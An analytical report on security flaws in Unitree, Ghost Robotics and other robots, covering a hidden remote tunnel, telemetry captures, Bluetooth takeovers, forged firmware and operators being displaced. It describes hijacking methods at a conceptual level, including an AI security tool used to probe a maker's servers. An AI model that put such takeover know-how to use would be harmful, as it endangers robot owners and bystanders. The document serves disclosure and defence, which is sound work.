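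The claim that the robot is "completely offline by default" fits the known setup. A new Go1 creates its own Wi-Fi hotspot, which the support document tells users to connect their computers to, and the robot reached the internet only after someone gave it a connection. Unitree's statement that very few machines were online is also consistent with the two active robots the researchers found. The weakness of this defence is that the client opened the tunnel automatically, without the owners choosing it, when they put the robot online, perhaps to download software or work with it from another room. At least 1,919 robots connected over the years.

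In its fifth argument, Unitree said hackers had "illegally obtained" the key. It said the tunnel supplier provided, stored and checked the key, so the key's disclosure had nothing to do with Unitree's own security. The published accounts do not establish how the researchers got the key, and CyberInsider refers only to a "recovered" key. If it leaked from the supplier, Unitree has a point about the immediate cause. However, Unitree chose the supplier and put the client on every robot. According to its own statement, it also changed the key itself on March 24, and being able to do that gave it at least some responsibility for the key. The owners had no comparable control, and most could not have known the supplier existed. Another company has since acquired the supplier, so control of the service may have changed hands without the owners knowing.

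The statement adds that Unitree's update servers for overseas robots are outside mainland China. That may matter for data protection law, but a server's location does not determine who can log in to it.

Finally, Unitree said that its later models, the Go2, B2, H1 and G1, had never used this tunnel and had a "more secure upgraded version" instead. Nobody appears to have published evidence of the tunnel on a later model. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* listed ten serious weaknesses in the Go2 and its associated software, and the CloudSail tunnel was not among them, although an audit can miss things. The claim of better security is more doubtful, because in September 2025 the same two researchers disclosed a different flaw that allowed a complete takeover of all four models. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, concluded that Unitree had not carried security improvements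 consistently from one generation to the next.

### Spying, or an unfinished product

Makris told Axios that he could not say whether Unitree had meant to create a tool for surveillance or whether the tunnel was the result of "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". In their report, the researchers asked whether Unitree had intended the service only for China and, if so, why robots everywhere joined it automatically. They also asked whether the unfinished payment page was there as an excuse in case someone found the client. John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee in the US House of Representatives, called the tunnel intentional.

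The tunnel seems more likely to be left over from an abandoned product than to have been built for spying. The payment page, the service agreement and the remains of an older tunnel client all suggest that the company was trying to sell remote control and never finished the product. A company that wanted to spy on its customers would also have had reason to hide the client better and to avoid a default password that let other people in. Even if the tunnel was built for customers, anyone who can obtain the key can use it, including a government that can compel the companies involved.

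The motive makes no difference to who could see through the robot's cameras in 2024, but it matters more to someone deciding whether to buy the next model. A careless company can improve its engineering and documentation, but a buyer who suspects deliberate spying would have little reason to trust either. Makris told IEEE Spectrum, when discussing the later flaws, that both explanations were "equally bad".

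### Why cancelling the key left the tunnel in place

The tunnel consisted of the client on the robot, the CloudSail service, and the key that authorized commands to the service. On March 23 or 24 Unitree cancelled the key. Anyone who had the old key could no longer list the robots or open a tunnel, which ended the access that Makris and Finisterre had demonstrated. But the client remained on every Go1 and still launched at start-up. AHA! warned that the problem would return if Unitree issued another valid key, so it advised owners to disable the client.

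The shutdown on March 29 went further, since the tunnel can't work without a service for the client to connect to. But owners can't check that the service is closed to Go1s, or stop Unitree or the supplier from reopening it. If a laboratory stored its Go1 in 2023 and switches it on again today, the same client will start up and try to connect.

Removing the client from the robot makes a new key useless, because no program on the robot would respond. The owner has to log in to the Raspberry Pi, turn off the client and move its files so that they do not run at the next start. This takes a robotics student a few minutes but may be too difficult for many people who bought the robot as a companion. Unitree could have sent an update that deleted the client, but there is no sign that it did, and OpenCVE still lists no fix from the company. Unitree says it had discontinued the Go1 about two years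 earlier.

Removing the client would not make the robot secure. The factory login would still work for anyone who can reach the robot over the local network, and changing it can break other functions. Another entry from July 2025, NIST's *CVE-2025-45467 Detail*, reports that the Go1 checks a software update only against a checksum, a short code calculated from the file. A checksum can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who alters the file can calculate a new one. The robot therefore cannot verify that an update comes from Unitree, and an altered update could put a tunnel back.

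Makris and Finisterre advised owners to disconnect the robot from the network permanently and to search their logs for signs of a break-in. CyberInsider suggested checking firewall records for past connections to CloudSail. These records can show when a robot joined the service. They are less likely to show whether anyone was watching, because traffic from an intruder would look much the same as traffic from a Unitree engineer.

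## The 2025 measurements of data sent by the Unitree G1 humanoid

Unitree says its later robots never used the Go1's tunnel, but that claim does not cover the data they send to the company automatically. In September 2025 Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, published a detailed account of what one of them, the G1 humanoid, sends. His recording shows that the robot regularly reported its own condition to remote servers. He also warned that it could be sending sound, video and maps of its surroundings, but the parts of the recording he published contain none of these.

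The evidence comes from two papers by Mayoral-Vilches about the same tests. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, the full report, gives most of the numbers and a sample of the data. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) summarises the tests in a few pages and adds a caveat that affects how to read both papers.

### Reading the data before encryption

The G1 encrypts its reports with TLS 1.3, a recent version of the encryption that protects web pages, so a recording of the network traffic alone would not reveal their contents. Mayoral-Vilches had full access to his own robot, so he could copy the data before it was encrypted. He attached a probe to the encryption library function that receives readable text from the robot's programs, and copied the text as it came in. The capture ran for 10 minutes on September 9, 2025.

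The captured text is strong evidence of what the robot sent, because it came directly from the robot's own programs. It is weaker evidence of what the robot did not send, because the probe covered only programs that use that function. Live video over WebRTC normally uses a different method of encryption, so the probe could have missed a video stream.

Two programs on the robot kept connections open to message brokers. One reported the robot's state, at a configured interval of 300 seconds, and the other handled updates. Both connected within five seconds of start-up and reconnected within seconds if the link broke.

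Each report contained 4.5 to 4.6 KB of structured text. In the sample that Mayoral-Vilches printed, the battery was 44% charged, the robot was leaning by a degree or two, and one motor was at 37 °C and running on 48 volts. The report also gave the voltage of individual battery cells, the position of each joint, processor load and memory use (about 3.1 of 8.3 GB), and it listed the running programs, including the one for walking. An engineer could use this information to diagnose a fault such as an overheating knee. Neither paper lists sound, pictures or maps among the contents of the captured reports.

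### Data rates that do not match

One 4.6 KB report every 300 seconds averages about 123 bits per second, which would add up to 1.3 MB a day. But both papers also give a rate of 1.03 megabits per second (Mbps) to the main server, which is about 8,400 times higher and would add up to 11 GB a day.

| Figure in the papers | Average rate | Amount per day, if sustained |
|---|---|---|
| One 4.6 KB report every 300 seconds | 123 bits per second | 1.3 MB |
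| 187,378 bytes to the main server in 10 minutes | 2,500 bits per second | 27 MB |
| 27,301 bytes to the second server in 10 minutes | 360 bits per second | 3.9 MB |
| 1.03 Mbps to the main server | 1,030,000 bits per second | 11 GB |
| 0.39 Mbps to the second server | 390,000 bits per second | 4.2 GB |

A connection running at 1 Mbps all day could carry live video, while 123 bits per second is far too little even for a phone call.

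The byte counts in the full report show that the higher rates cannot be averages for the session. At 1.03 Mbps, the robot would have sent the main server about 77 MB in 10 minutes. It sent less than 0.2 MB, roughly 1/400 of that amount. The second server received less than a thousandth of what its reported rate implies. Mayoral-Vilches nevertheless called the transmission "steady" and took the rates as a sign that someone could monitor the robot in real time.

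The most likely explanation is that 1.03 Mbps was the connection's speed during short bursts. Mayoral-Vilches called the figures "delivery rates", and Linux, the robot's operating system, keeps a statistic with that name for each connection. Linux estimates the rate from how quickly the other end acknowledges recent packets, so the figure can be high even if the connection is idle most of the time. At 1.03 Mbps, a 4.6 KB report takes about 36 milliseconds to send, and the robot could then send almost nothing for the rest of the five minutes.

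The robot sent 187 KB to the main server, but two or three reports in 10 minutes would total at most 14 KB. Some of the rest was probably overhead from setting up and maintaining an encrypted connection, and some may have been messages that neither paper describes. Alternatively, the counter may have been running since the connection opened, before the capture started. The total equals about 41 reports, which would take the robot nearly three and a half hours to send at the stated interval.

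Even if the robot sent all 187 KB in 10 minutes, that is too little for continuous audio or video. Ordinary compressed speech needs several times as much data, and video needs hundreds of times as much. But 187 KB could hold about a minute of speech or a few small photos. The byte counts are therefore good evidence that the G1 was not streaming sound or video to these two servers during the session, but they can't rule out an occasional clip.

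The measurements also leave out a third server, to which the G1's chat program kept a separate connection open. Mayoral-Vilches suggested that transcripts of conversations could travel over this connection. It seems the most likely route for an owner's words to leave the robot, because a voice assistant that relies on a remote AI model has to send it the question in some form. Neither paper gives the contents or size of this traffic. The chat program also did not check the server's certificate, so someone positioned between the robot and the server could impersonate the server.

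### What the cameras and microphones show

Inside the robot, Mayoral-Vilches found more than 40 active data streams, including microphone audio, depth-camera video, laser-scanner measurements, three-dimensional maps and satellite positioning data. He also found a software library for sending video through an Amazon cloud service. The voice program used about 14% of the robot's memory. The robot gave no light or sound signal to people nearby that its microphones were on.

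These findings show what the G1 could send, but the robot would need most of these streams even if it never contacted a server. It needs the laser scanner to find its way around, and a voice assistant has to listen for speech. The video library can show owners a live picture on their phones. In the full report, Mayoral-Vilches described the streams as collected "for potential transmission", which is a weaker claim than reporting that the robot was seen transmitting them.

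In the shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches acknowledged this gap more directly, writing before his list of audio, visual and mapping channels that "our limited telemetry inspection didn't allow us to confirm this". He then argued that someone could use the channels for surveillance, given how little information the robot gives its owner. That risk is a reasonable argument for investigating further, but battery and motor data are still the only contents he demonstrated.

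The G1 does not encrypt its internal streams, so according to the shorter paper, someone on the same local network could collect sound, video and laser scans just by listening to the traffic. A laboratory that blocked every connection to Unitree's servers would still have this problem if it put the robot on a network shared with visitors.

Mayoral-Vilches also argued that Unitree had designed the software to stop owners from turning surveillance off. A supervising program restarts the telemetry program if someone stops it, and the settings files are encrypted, so the owner has no practical way to turn telemetry off. But this is poor evidence of motive, because the same supervisor manages the programs for balance and walking, which need to restart after a crash. Elsewhere in the report, Mayoral-Vilches attributes the protections to Unitree's investment in guarding its intellectual property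 and users' data.

### How the claim grew

Mayoral-Vilches made the strongest version of the claim in the abstract of the full report, where he wrote that the robot transmits information "including audio, visual, spatial, and actuator data". His concluding chapter lists battery data, orientation, motor positions and program status, which matches the capture. The abstract of the shorter paper refers to "multi-modal" sensor data. Battery, tilt sensor and motor readings fit that description, but many readers will think of cameras and microphones.

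The captured samples do not show the robot sending audio, video or spatial data, although Help Net Security reported that they do in *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*. IEEE Spectrum was more careful and wrote that the telemetry could potentially include such data. Recorded Future (2026) also used the word "potentially" but concluded that a robot in a plant or laboratory may be mapping its environment in real time.

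The academic survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* has a similar problem. It presents the finding as repeated audio capture sent to distant servers, although it relied on public information and included no measurements of its own. Someone who looked up the G1 in 2026 could therefore find the audio claim in several sources that appear separate but all rely on the same 10 minutes of traffic.

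### Who measured it, and who has checked

Alias Robotics had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. The company develops Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an AI system that looks for security flaws, with funding from the European Innovation Council. In work described in the second half of both papers, Mayoral-Vilches installed CAI on the G1 and had it look for weaknesses in Unitree's servers. The broker refused a connection without credentials. CAI then prepared further attacks, which the team did not carry out. The full report concludes that organisations using humanoids need defensive AI systems of this kind.

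This interest gives more reason to doubt the broad conclusions than to doubt the capture itself. The printed report is specific enough for Unitree to dispute, and another researcher with full access to a G1 could repeat the test. Mayoral-Vilches also rated the G1's security as the most mature he had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests he wasn't interested only in discrediting the company. Still, the full report contains careless mistakes besides those in the data rates. One table lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, although the same report describes an encryption key that is identical on every G1.

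The shorter paper states that Alias Robotics reported the findings to the manufacturer before publication. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree had ignored earlier disclosures and repeated attempts to contact it. After other researchers published a Bluetooth flaw that month, Unitree announced it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to robots soon. No published capture appears to show whether the G1's telemetry changed afterwards.

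CIIRC CTU judged that the public evidence on the G1 was limited, rested mainly on the two papers and had not been independently replicated at scale across software versions. The two papers share an author and a data capture, so they provide less evidence than two independent studies would. A replication could also get different results even if the original measurements were correct, because Unitree can change what the robot reports by sending an update, and a G1 in China may use different servers from one in Europe.

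Later research has not filled the gap. *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, from Shandong University and City University of Hong Kong, intercepted traffic from Unitree's Go2 and tested its cloud services to find ways to break in. None of its ten findings measures how much telemetry the Go2 sends. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a later paper that used the same CAI tool, examined three consumer robots from other makers. One sent unencrypted telemetry that included its location, and its log recorded more than 20 upload attempts about two seconds apart. The G1's encrypted five-minute reports seem fairly restrained by comparison, but these results add no new information about the G1.

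In May 2026, a video by Benn Jordan, a musician and YouTuber who also investigates technology, drew new attention to Unitree. Jordan had bought one of its robot dogs to guard his chickens. Hackaday's *The Dark Side of Unitree Robot Dogs* (2026) reported that he found suspicious traffic to Chinese servers when the robot's software detected no one watching it. Gizmodo's *Man Finds Robot Dog Is Bad at Protecting His Chickens* quotes Jordan as concluding that "some, if not all" Unitree robots secretly send heavily encrypted information to China.

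Both articles are second-hand accounts of a different robot, so they cannot confirm the G1 findings. Encrypted traffic shows only that a robot contacts a server, which the Alias Robotics papers had already established for the G1. Traffic that stops when someone inspects the robot would be important evidence of concealment, but neither article contains the recording needed to show this, which would have to cover traffic with and without the inspection.

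### What a better capture would need

The simplest improvement would be to record traffic at the router for several days. An owner can do this without breaking into the robot. The router can count every byte that the G1 sends through it to each destination, whatever encryption the robot uses. CIIRC CTU recommends that organisations with sensitive information capture packets from a robot's first start-up as part of their acceptance tests. A longer recording would also catch data that the robot stores and sends later, which a 10-minute session could easily miss.

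Testers could then change one thing at a time. They might leave the robot in a silent room for an hour, play recorded speech for the next hour and compare how much data it sends. They could also compare traffic with the camera covered and uncovered, or while the robot walks through rooms it has not mapped. The phone app should stay closed during these tests, because watching live video creates legitimate traffic that could look like surveillance.

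A rise in traffic during the speech test would suggest that the robot was sending out sound or a transcript. To tell which, testers would still need to read the data before encryption, as Mayoral-Vilches did, and add probes for the chat program and live video. They would also need to test several robots with different software versions.

Testers should also check for a cellular modem, whose traffic would bypass the router. Mayoral-Vilches listed none on the G1, but the start-up scripts he reconstructed include one whose name refers to SIM card settings. That script may be there only because Unitree uses the same software on several models. Opening the robot or scanning for radio signals would show whether it has a modem.

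### The argument under European privacy law

Mayoral-Vilches argued that the telemetry violates two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 6 requires a legal basis for using personal data, and he found no way for the owner to give or refuse consent. Article 13 requires organisations to tell people when they collect personal data from them, and he found no such notice.

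Both articles apply only if the reports contain personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. The temperature of a motor in a university's robot may not relate to anyone. Reports from a robot in a private home are more likely to be personal data if Unitree can link them to the owner's account, because they would show when the robot was in use and therefore when someone was probably home. CIIRC CTU points out that motor and orientation data can reveal habits and routines if a company collects them for long enough. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in AI-driven robots, cites studies in which researchers inferred household routines from the size and timing of a robot vacuum's encrypted traffic.

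CIIRC CTU adds that long-term data can indirectly reveal the layout of a building. The reports Mayoral-Vilches captured are less likely to do so. They give the robot's heading and joint angles every five minutes, but the sample contains no position, and a G1 could cross a building between two reports. Recordings of sound or video would make the legal case much easier, which is another reason the unconfirmed part of the claim matters.

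The argument about Article 6 is incomplete because consent is only one of six legal bases. Unitree might say that it needs the data to provide a service the owner has bought, or that it has a legitimate interest in finding faults. It would then have to show that the data was necessary and, if it relied on a legitimate interest, that the owner's rights did not outweigh that interest. The EU's separate ePrivacy rules probably support the complaint about consent better. They generally require consent before a company reads information from a user's connected device, unless reading it is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. They apply even if the information is not personal.

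Mayoral-Vilches's point about Article 13 is the stronger of the two. A company with a valid reason to collect personal data must still tell people why it collects the data, who receives it and whether it will leave the EU. The full report found "no evidence of privacy policies", which is too sweeping if it refers to Unitree as a whole, because Unitree's *Privacy Policy* (2022) and *Privacy Policy* (2023) both ask users of the company's apps and services to agree to its handling of their data. But both policies predate the G1, which went on sale in 2024. A policy in an app would also do little to inform a colleague or family member who uses the robot without opening the app.

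The location of the servers is also uncertain. Mayoral-Vilches placed them in China and warned that Chinese law could give the government access to the data. However, the robot's settings name one server for China and a "global" one as the default elsewhere. His company is Spanish, so his robot presumably used the global server, and an internet address alone is weak evidence of where a computer is. As with Unitree's update servers, an owner in Europe would also need to know who can log in, which the location does not show.

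Mayoral-Vilches also argued that the lack of an opt-out breaks California's consumer privacy law. That law's general right to opt out covers the sale of personal information and its sharing for advertising, and neither paper shows that Unitree sold data or shared it for that purpose. No data protection authority appears to have ruled publicly on the G1's telemetry.

### Spot as an example of disclosed telemetry

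Boston Dynamics collects similar information from Spot but tells owners about it. Its *Spot Privacy Notice*, updated on January 15, 2026, distinguishes routine performance metrics from more detailed service logs.

Spot sends performance metrics automatically whenever the robot or its control tablet is connected to the internet. The metrics include the robot's serial number, operating time, distance walked and number of falls, along with faults, collisions and general information about its maps. The company excludes images, sound and detailed laser scans. Owners can read the metrics on the tablet or through the robot's programming interface.

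Spot's service logs can be much more revealing than the captured G1 reports. They contain raw sensor data and may include images and sound, unless the owner has turned off image logging. The owner chooses whether Spot sends the logs automatically or only when Boston Dynamics asks for them. The company advises customers to send only images and sound they are comfortable letting its engineers see or hear. It deletes the logs six months after upload if it no longer needs them, but keeps performance metrics for as long as they are useful for improving the robot.

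Owners cannot always turn off data collection that a company discloses. Customers with the Explorer version of Spot, for example, cannot turn off performance metrics, though Enterprise customers can. Boston Dynamics also encrypts the service logs to protect details of Spot's internal systems, so nobody outside the company can read them. Owners therefore cannot check exactly what a log contains, and must either trust the notice or refuse to send the log.

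Spot can also work without an internet connection, but Boston Dynamics requires owners to periodically connect the tablet to the robot and then to the internet, so that the tablet can pass on diagnostic data. Someone who monitored only the robot's own connection would miss that transfer.

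## Takeover at close range and displaced operators, 2025 to 2026

Blocking the G1's telemetry at the router does not stop someone nearby from connecting to the robot over Bluetooth with a phone. In September 2025 and again in August 2026, researchers showed that a person within Bluetooth range could take over Unitree robots through the connection meant for initial setup. Researchers in Spain found flaws in a US-made robot dog that let an intruder connect alongside its operator unnoticed, or disconnect the operator and keep control.

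### Why setup is a weak point

During initial setup, a robot must accept instructions from someone it cannot identify. It is vulnerable to takeover if it keeps accepting setup messages from any device in range after the owner has finished, and if every unit protects those messages with the same secret key. Anyone who buys one robot can then extract the key from its software and use it to send setup messages to any other unit in range.

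A safer design gives each robot its own secret, perhaps printed on a label under the battery, and accepts new Wi-Fi details only for a minute or two after someone presses a button on the robot. Each Spot has its own key, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*.

Setup programs also need unusually broad rights, because they rewrite the robot's network settings and restart its Wi-Fi. An error in such a program can give an intruder the same rights. On Unitree's robots, this meant root access, which is complete control of the computer.

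### UniPwn

On September 20, 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who had exposed the Go1's tunnel, published a set of flaws they named UniPwn. The flaws affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids because the four models share much of their software. According to the US vulnerability database (NVD, 2025), the firmware of all Unitree models derives from MIT Cheetah, code from a university research robot, and has one main branch for humanoids and another for quadrupeds. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

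The robots encrypted their setup messages, but every unit used the same key, which Makris had already posted on X in July. AHA! concluded that the login check behind the key amounted to no authentication. Another error in how the robots handled Wi-Fi details let an intruder run commands with root access.

The demonstration Makris and Finisterre released only restarted the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could instead install software that secretly sends out data and blocks new firmware. If so, a later fix might never reach a robot that an intruder already controlled.

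The severity scores did not reflect the combined risk of these flaws. BeyondMachines' *Command Injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree Robots* lists four CVE entries with scores from 4.7 to 8.2. The shared key scored 5.0 and the weak login check 4.7, both medium. CVSS rates each flaw separately, so an owner who looked up only the shared key would not have learned that it gave access to the whole robot when combined with the other flaws. AHA! warned against treating two errors in the setup software as one, since each can be exploited and fixed without the other.

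### Could it spread?

Makris and Finisterre called UniPwn "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find others in Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. This was plausible because each robot has a Bluetooth radio, and the shared key meant that an infected one needed no further secret to attack another. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* pointed out that real spread would depend on how owners configure, patch and use their robots. It would also depend on distance, since a robot dog in a house usually has no other robot in range, while a university laboratory may keep several in one room.

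Chinese researchers later demonstrated one step of such a spread. At GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, a compromised robot used short-range wireless signals to infect a second one that was not connected to any network, according to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*. This is good evidence that keeping a robot offline is not enough to protect it, but it does not show an outbreak, which would require each infected robot to infect more than one other on average.

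*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports that Qu Shipei of the security firm Darknavy took control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The light on its head turned from blue to red, it stopped responding to its controller, and at Qu's command it rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Qu's colleague Xiao Xuangan said that an intruder who has gained access can bypass the official controller and activate the motors directly. His team had also taken control of a robot dog from another Chinese company, Deep Robotics, in an hour.

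The conference abstract for Qu's *Skynet Starter Kit* lists Bluetooth, local Wi-Fi and LoRa radio as ways for a nearby attacker to hijack Unitree's humanoids. Neither the abstract nor the article identifies the flaw used in the one-minute demonstration, so it is unclear whether fixing UniPwn would have prevented it.

Part of the cause may be who bought the early machines. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, told Qiao that about 80% of Unitree's quadrupeds in 2024 went to research, education and consumer uses. To make debugging easier, the robots often shipped with remote login and low-level control switched on, which makers of mature products such as cars usually turn off. Those functions may be useful to a research group but probably not to a police force. Nottinghamshire Police in England had begun testing a Go2 by September 2025. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he and Finisterre had tried to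 warn the force before publishing but got no answer.

### Four months of contact

Makris and Finisterre first wrote to Unitree on May 14, 2025, according to BeyondMachines. They tried LinkedIn, GitHub and numerous email addresses, and the company set up a dedicated security address only after two weeks of discussion. The two sides discussed a possible bounty, a payment for reporting flaws, before the exchange slowed. During June and July the researchers also pressed Unitree about code it had borrowed from MIT and obscured with encryption. Combining a licensing complaint with a security report probably did not help, but it did not justify leaving the flaws unfixed.

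Unitree told Makris and Finisterre that a fix would need full system iterations lasting quarters or years. IEEE Spectrum reports that the company stopped replying in July, while BeyondMachines reports that it stopped around early September, when it announced a target valuation of $7 billion for its stock market listing. Makris and Finisterre published a little over four months after their first message, well past the usual 90-day disclosure period. Makris's posting of the key in July is harder to defend, because it came within that period and gave strangers an essential part of the attack while owners had no fix.

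On September 29, nine days after publication, Unitree acknowledged "security vulnerabilities and network-related issues" on LinkedIn and said it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon. The passage IEEE Spectrum quoted gives no models, firmware versions or dates, so an owner could not use it to check a particular robot. The announcement also seems hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate of quarters or years. Unitree may have had a complete redesign in mind in the summer and settled for narrower repairs once the flaws were public.

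There is some evidence that the problem lasted longer on some machines. In May 2026 Hackaday reported that Benn Jordan had found an easily exploited flaw in the Wi-Fi setup of a Unitree robot dog, and the description closely matches UniPwn. But the article gives no firmware version and lists the Go1's tunnel flaw among the same findings, so the model and the age of its software are uncertain.

### Updates that anyone could rebuild

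Makris next found that Unitree encrypts its firmware files with a key derived from values stored in the robots' own update software. The same key encrypts and decrypts a file, so someone who extracts those values can decrypt an update, alter it and encrypt it again. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the robot cannot distinguish the altered file from a genuine Unitree update. On February 26, 2026, Makris released a tool that unpacks and repacks the updates.

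AHA! suggested digital signatures as a defence. The maker would sign each update with a private key that never leaves the company, and the robot would carry only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. An intruder who took a robot apart would then find nothing useful for forging updates.

The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling in February 2026. According to its NVD entry, there was no publicly documented way, at the time of publication, to slip an altered update into a robot without its owner's knowledge. AHA! scored the flaw 7.8 on the assumption that the attacker has local access and a user takes some action. The flaw by itself therefore mainly helps people with physical access to the robot, such as a reseller or a repair shop. AHA! warned that they could destroy the robot or install a backdoor that survives later updates. An attacker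 who also took over the robot through Bluetooth could use the flaw to gain lasting control after a few minutes of access.

Owners may have mixed feelings about a repair, because the tool that lets an intruder alter firmware also lets a laboratory inspect what Unitree has installed and, in principle, remove a program the laboratory does not want. Requiring signed firmware would shut out the intruder but leave Unitree as the only party able to change the software, unless it gave owners a way to approve their own software.

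### UniBLEed

The security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months examining a G1 EDU, the version of the humanoid sold separately from the basic G1. He published his results as UniBLEed on August 27, 2026. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected.

The G1 EDU he tested had its own Bluetooth key instead of sharing one with the whole fleet. Any nearby device could request the key, but the robot gave it out only in a locked form that Unitree's cloud could open. In theory this was harmless, because the owner's app had to ask the cloud to unlock the key. But the cloud checked only that the request came from a valid Unitree account, not that the account owned the robot. A stranger with a free account could therefore obtain the key to someone else's G1 (The Hacker News, *Two Unitree G1 EDU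 Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, added that the same key protected the exchange that sets up the robot's WebRTC link. The key let Laflamme use the Wi-Fi setup functions, where a memory error gave him root access to the computer that controls walking. He reported that someone on the local network could also get root access through the G1's AI chat service. He wrote that an intruder could listen and watch through the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), or replace its onboard AI models and switch off collision detection.

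Laflamme called UniBLEed wormable as well, but he tested it on only two robots in one room. A robot infected through UniPwn already had the key to every other robot, whereas one infected through UniBLEed needed a new key for each target. Only Unitree's cloud could unlock those keys, so the company could stop the spread at that single point.

In July 2026 Unitree added the missing ownership check to its server, which stopped Laflamme's demonstration from working on any G1 without any action by the owners. The Hacker News noted that the method still works for someone whose account is bound to the robot or who already holds its key. Anyone who collected keys before July may therefore still be able to get in, unless Unitree has since replaced those keys.

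Fixing the errors on the robot itself required new firmware. On August 28, The Hacker News could not confirm a fixed version in any guidance from Unitree. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) later reported that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on September 1 and that this version reportedly blocks the attack. Owners should install it, but Laflamme had not checked the fix himself, so they have no independent test to rely on.

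### What changed at Unitree

Laflamme described working with Unitree as close to ideal. The company corrected its server within about two months of his report and helped verify the findings. According to Paganini, it paid him $5,000 on August 6, with $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the chat service flaw. In December, Modern Robotics gave his total as $6,700, and the difference may reflect a later payment.

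That is a marked change from the summer of 2025. One likely reason is that Unitree set up a security department in the second half of that year, which Deep Robotics and another Chinese maker, EngineAI, had not done by December, Qiao reported. Unitree had also just been publicly embarrassed twice, over the Go1 and UniPwn, and was preparing to sell shares.

Still, the evidence of reform comes mostly from one researcher's experience. Makris and AHA! published the firmware flaw in February 2026 without notifying Unitree. AHA! cited "past hostility" to such reports. That decision is understandable after the events of 2025, but it denied the new department a chance to handle the report better and left owners with no fix on the day the tool became public.

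Unitree's code has improved less clearly than its correspondence. On October 24, 2026, another critical flaw in the Go2 appeared in the CVE catalogue, with a score of 9.4. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) classifies it as command injection, the same general type of error as in UniPwn, and lists no known exploitation. The flaw affects firmware versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4. It suggests that Unitree had been fixing individual errors without changing the coding practices that led to them, though it does not prove that the company neglected its earlier fixes.

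### The second operator of the Vision 60

Armed forces and security teams use Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a rugged robot dog. On July 27, 2026, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) described three flaws involving version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio found the flaws.

In the simplest flaw, CVE-2026-12989, the robot's administration page required no login. Anyone connected to the robot's own Wi-Fi network could open the page, watch the cameras, steer the robot, manage its sensors and issue commands, including the emergency stop.

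CVE-2026-12990 allowed a hidden second operator because the robot accepted several sessions at once without properly checking the connecting apps. An intruder with a modified app could join while the rightful operator was using the robot, watch the live video and partly control the robot. The operator stayed connected and saw no sign of the intruder. If the robot then turned the wrong way, the operator might blame the terrain or a software fault and continue the mission. Spot's lease system makes it much harder for a second operator to join unnoticed.

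In CVE-2026-12991, the app and the robot could not cryptographically verify that messages came from each other. An intruder on the local network could therefore get between them, disconnect the operator's controller and prevent the operator from regaining control. The operator would notice, but too late to stop the takeover.

A displaced operator can no longer steer the robot or command it to stop. INCIBE's advisory does not cover whether the Vision 60 halts by itself when it loses contact with its controller, as Spot can, or whether an intruder's messages would keep it running. Someone might have to approach the robot to stop it. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* calculates that a 50 kg robot moving at 3 m/s carries about 225 joules, as much as a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 m. The survey also warns that a delay of 50 milliseconds can make a quadruped miss a step on a staircase,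 so the disconnection itself could cause a fall.

INCIBE gave the hidden session a CVSS score of 7.7 and the other two flaws 8.7. All three have the same ratings for potential damage, and the hidden session scores lower only because it is harder to carry out. CVSS has no rating for whether the person in charge can tell that something is wrong, although this may matter most for human oversight of a robot.

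All three attacks require access to the robot's local network. Nine months earlier, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had described two ways to get it. At the time, the app contained the robot's Wi-Fi credentials, and the network ports on the robot's body accepted any device plugged into them. That advisory also covered a critical flaw, scored 9.2, that let an attacker impersonate the control tablet and take full control of the robot over Wi-Fi or 4G. Campazas Vega and Álvarez Aparicio worked on both sets of findings. The 2025 flaws affected version 0.27.2, and INCIBE's later advisory does not state whether version 5.5.0 fixed them.

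No public fix for the 2026 flaws has appeared. Both advisories list no solution, and INCIBE has not updated its CVE record for the flaw that locks out the operator since the day it was published. On December 4, 2026, Modern Robotics still listed no fix for the Vision 60. Ghost Robotics may have supplied one privately, since military customers rarely discuss such fixes. An unfixed robot would not be unusual. Modern Robotics cites a new database from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the Def Con conference, in which only 127 of 255 robot-specific flaws had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software.

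Without a fix, operators can protect the robot mainly by keeping strangers off its Wi-Fi. This is harder in the field than in a building because the network moves with the robot.

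## Access to whole fleets through manufacturers' servers in 2026

Unitree's cloud would unlock the Bluetooth key of any G1 for anyone with a free account, but an intruder still had to be near the robot to use it. In four other cases that became public in 2026, researchers got into fleets through the makers' servers and could have done so from anywhere in the world. The robots were vacuums, lawnmowers and desktop companions, most of them in private homes.

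### Genuine but not authorised

A manufacturer's server should make two checks when a phone or robot connects. Authentication confirms that the user or device is genuine, and authorisation determines which robots that user or device may command or read data from. If the server makes only the first check, anyone with one valid credential can access many robots.

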